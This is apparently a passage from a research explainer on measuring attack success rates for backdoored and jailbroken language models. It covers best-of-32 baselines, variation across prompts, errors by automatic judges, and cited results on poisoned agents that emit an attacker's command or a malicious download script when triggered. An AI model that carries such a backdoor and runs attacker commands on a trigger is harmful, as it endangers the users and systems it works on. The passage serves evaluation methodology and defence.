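An untriggered model that shows the behaviour in 2% of samples will show it at least once in 32 samples with probability $1 - 0.98^{32}$, or 48%. A best-of-32 ASR should therefore be compared with a best-of-32 baseline, not a single-sample one. Chouldechova and colleagues liken this kind of mismatch to judging a new treatment's two-year survival rate against the old treatment's three-year rate.

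Suppose the trigger raises the probability per sample from 2% to 3%. The best-of-32 ASR is then 62%, which is 60 points above the single-sample baseline but only 15 points above the best-of-32 baseline. With 200 samples, the rates without and with the trigger are 98.2% and 99.8%, so the difference almost disappears even though the single-sample difference is still one point.

The 48% figure also depends on the behaviour being equally likely on every prompt. The same average of 2% can give very different results if some prompts are more susceptible than others.

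| How the 2% is spread | Best-of-32 rate |
|---|---|
| 2% of samples on every prompt | 48% |
| 20% of samples on a tenth of the prompts, none on the rest | 10% |
| Every sample on 2% of the prompts, none on the rest | 2% |

An evaluator therefore can't calculate a best-of-32 baseline from the average single-sample rate, but can measure it directly by drawing 32 samples per prompt for the control as well. *The Great Pretender* (2026) describes SABER, a method that needs fewer samples. It models the spread across prompts with a Beta distribution and can estimate the best-of-1,000 rate from 100 samples.

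Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, report both kinds of rate. They trained models that carry out tasks by running computer commands, and counted a response as a success if it contained the attacker's command. One trigger was a rare string of characters, and the other was an ordinary-looking file path containing a particular company's name. With the rare string, their largest model's success rates, averaged over three training runs, were 1.8% per sample and 10.5% in 32 samples. With the file path, they were 50.9% and 92.7%. They prefer the 32-sample rate because a deployed model may meet the trigger many times and the attacker needs only one success.

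Their results also show how much the success rate can vary between prompts. In one run with the rare string, 3.96% of samples succeeded. The formula would predict a best-of-32 rate of 73%, but the measured rate was 20.0%. For prompts that produced the command at least once, it appeared in an average of about 6 of the 32 samples.

Repeated sampling can produce a high attack success rate (ASR) without a trigger or a backdoor. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) sent 50 harmful requests to Llama 2 without any attack. With one response per request, the ASR was 0% under all three of their scoring methods. With 100 responses per request, the ASR was 100% when measured by a search for refusal phrases, and 50% when measured by a language model that scored how specific and convincing the answers were.

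### Mistakes by automatic judges

The gap between 100% and 50% comes from the scoring. When the target is a kind of behaviour, researchers need a way to judge whether each response shows it, and they often use another language model. *Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors* (2026), for example, uses a language model to check whether a response is rude or refuses without a valid reason. *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) also defines ASR by judging each generated answer.

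If the judge wrongly counts some ordinary responses as successes, those errors become part of the baseline. Let $f$ be the share of ordinary responses that it wrongly counts and $m$ the share of real successes that it misses. If the true rate is $A$, the measured rate is

$$(1-m)A + f(1-A) = f + (1-m-f)A$$

A model that never shows the behaviour has a measured rate of $f$. If $f = 2\%$ and errors are independent, its best-of-32 rate is 48%, the same as if it showed the behaviour in 2% of samples.

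*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tested judges on 6,442 human-verified examples and found that they did only slightly better than chance on responses to adversarial attacks. The judges' false positives especially inflated the reported success of attacks that try many variations.

Subtracting a baseline removes the constant offset $f$ if the judge has the same error rates with and without the trigger, but the measured difference is still the true difference multiplied by $1-m-f$. Suppose the true rates are 10% without the trigger and 90% with it, and the judge has $f = 5\%$ and $m = 10\%$. The measured rates are then 13.5% and 81.5%, so the measured difference is 68 points instead of 80.

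The subtraction fails if the trigger changes the responses in a way that makes the judge misclassify them. Nguyen and colleagues tested a comparable problem by translating harmful requests into languages such as Zulu and translating the responses back. The search for refusal phrases counted 144 of 150 cases as successes, while the language-model judge counted only 4. Of the 50 responses they read, 31 translated the request without answering it. Untriggered responses in ordinary English would not reveal this error, so evaluators also need to check a sample of triggered responses by hand.

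### Exact strings

A clean-model correction is usually unnecessary when success requires a rare, exact string. Hu and colleagues' clean models never produced the attacker's command, which had to include a specific web address. Without the rare-string trigger, the fully trained poisoned models produced it in at most 0.06% of samples, and on at most 1.0% of prompts when each prompt was sampled 32 times. Subtracting 1.0 points from an ASR of 10.5% makes little difference. It would matter more for a weaker attack, such as the one with a poisoning rate of 0.0005% and a best-of-32 ASR of 1.4%, but that model scored 0% on the same tasks without the trigger.

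The result for the file-path trigger is less certain. Hu and colleagues tested it with requests to set up computer systems, but their controls don't include the same requests with a different path. The clean models' 0% shows that poisoning made the command appear, but not how much of the 92.7% depended on the path, because the poisoned model might produce the command for setup requests in general. The researchers excluded download and installation requests from the rare-string test for this reason.

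A near-zero rate in clean models also doesn't guarantee a near-zero rate in a poisoned model without the trigger. Li and colleagues tested an attack meant to make a model run a malicious download script only when a certain phrase appeared. With half of the training examples poisoned, all five models had an ASR of 100% with the phrase, but their rates without it were 5%, 70%, 85%, 100% and 100%. Clean models would almost never produce that script, so the poisoning effect is close to 100 points for all five, but the phrase made no difference for two of them. All five still followed every untriggered instruction correctly by the researchers' measure, so a test of ordinary performance would have missed the problem.
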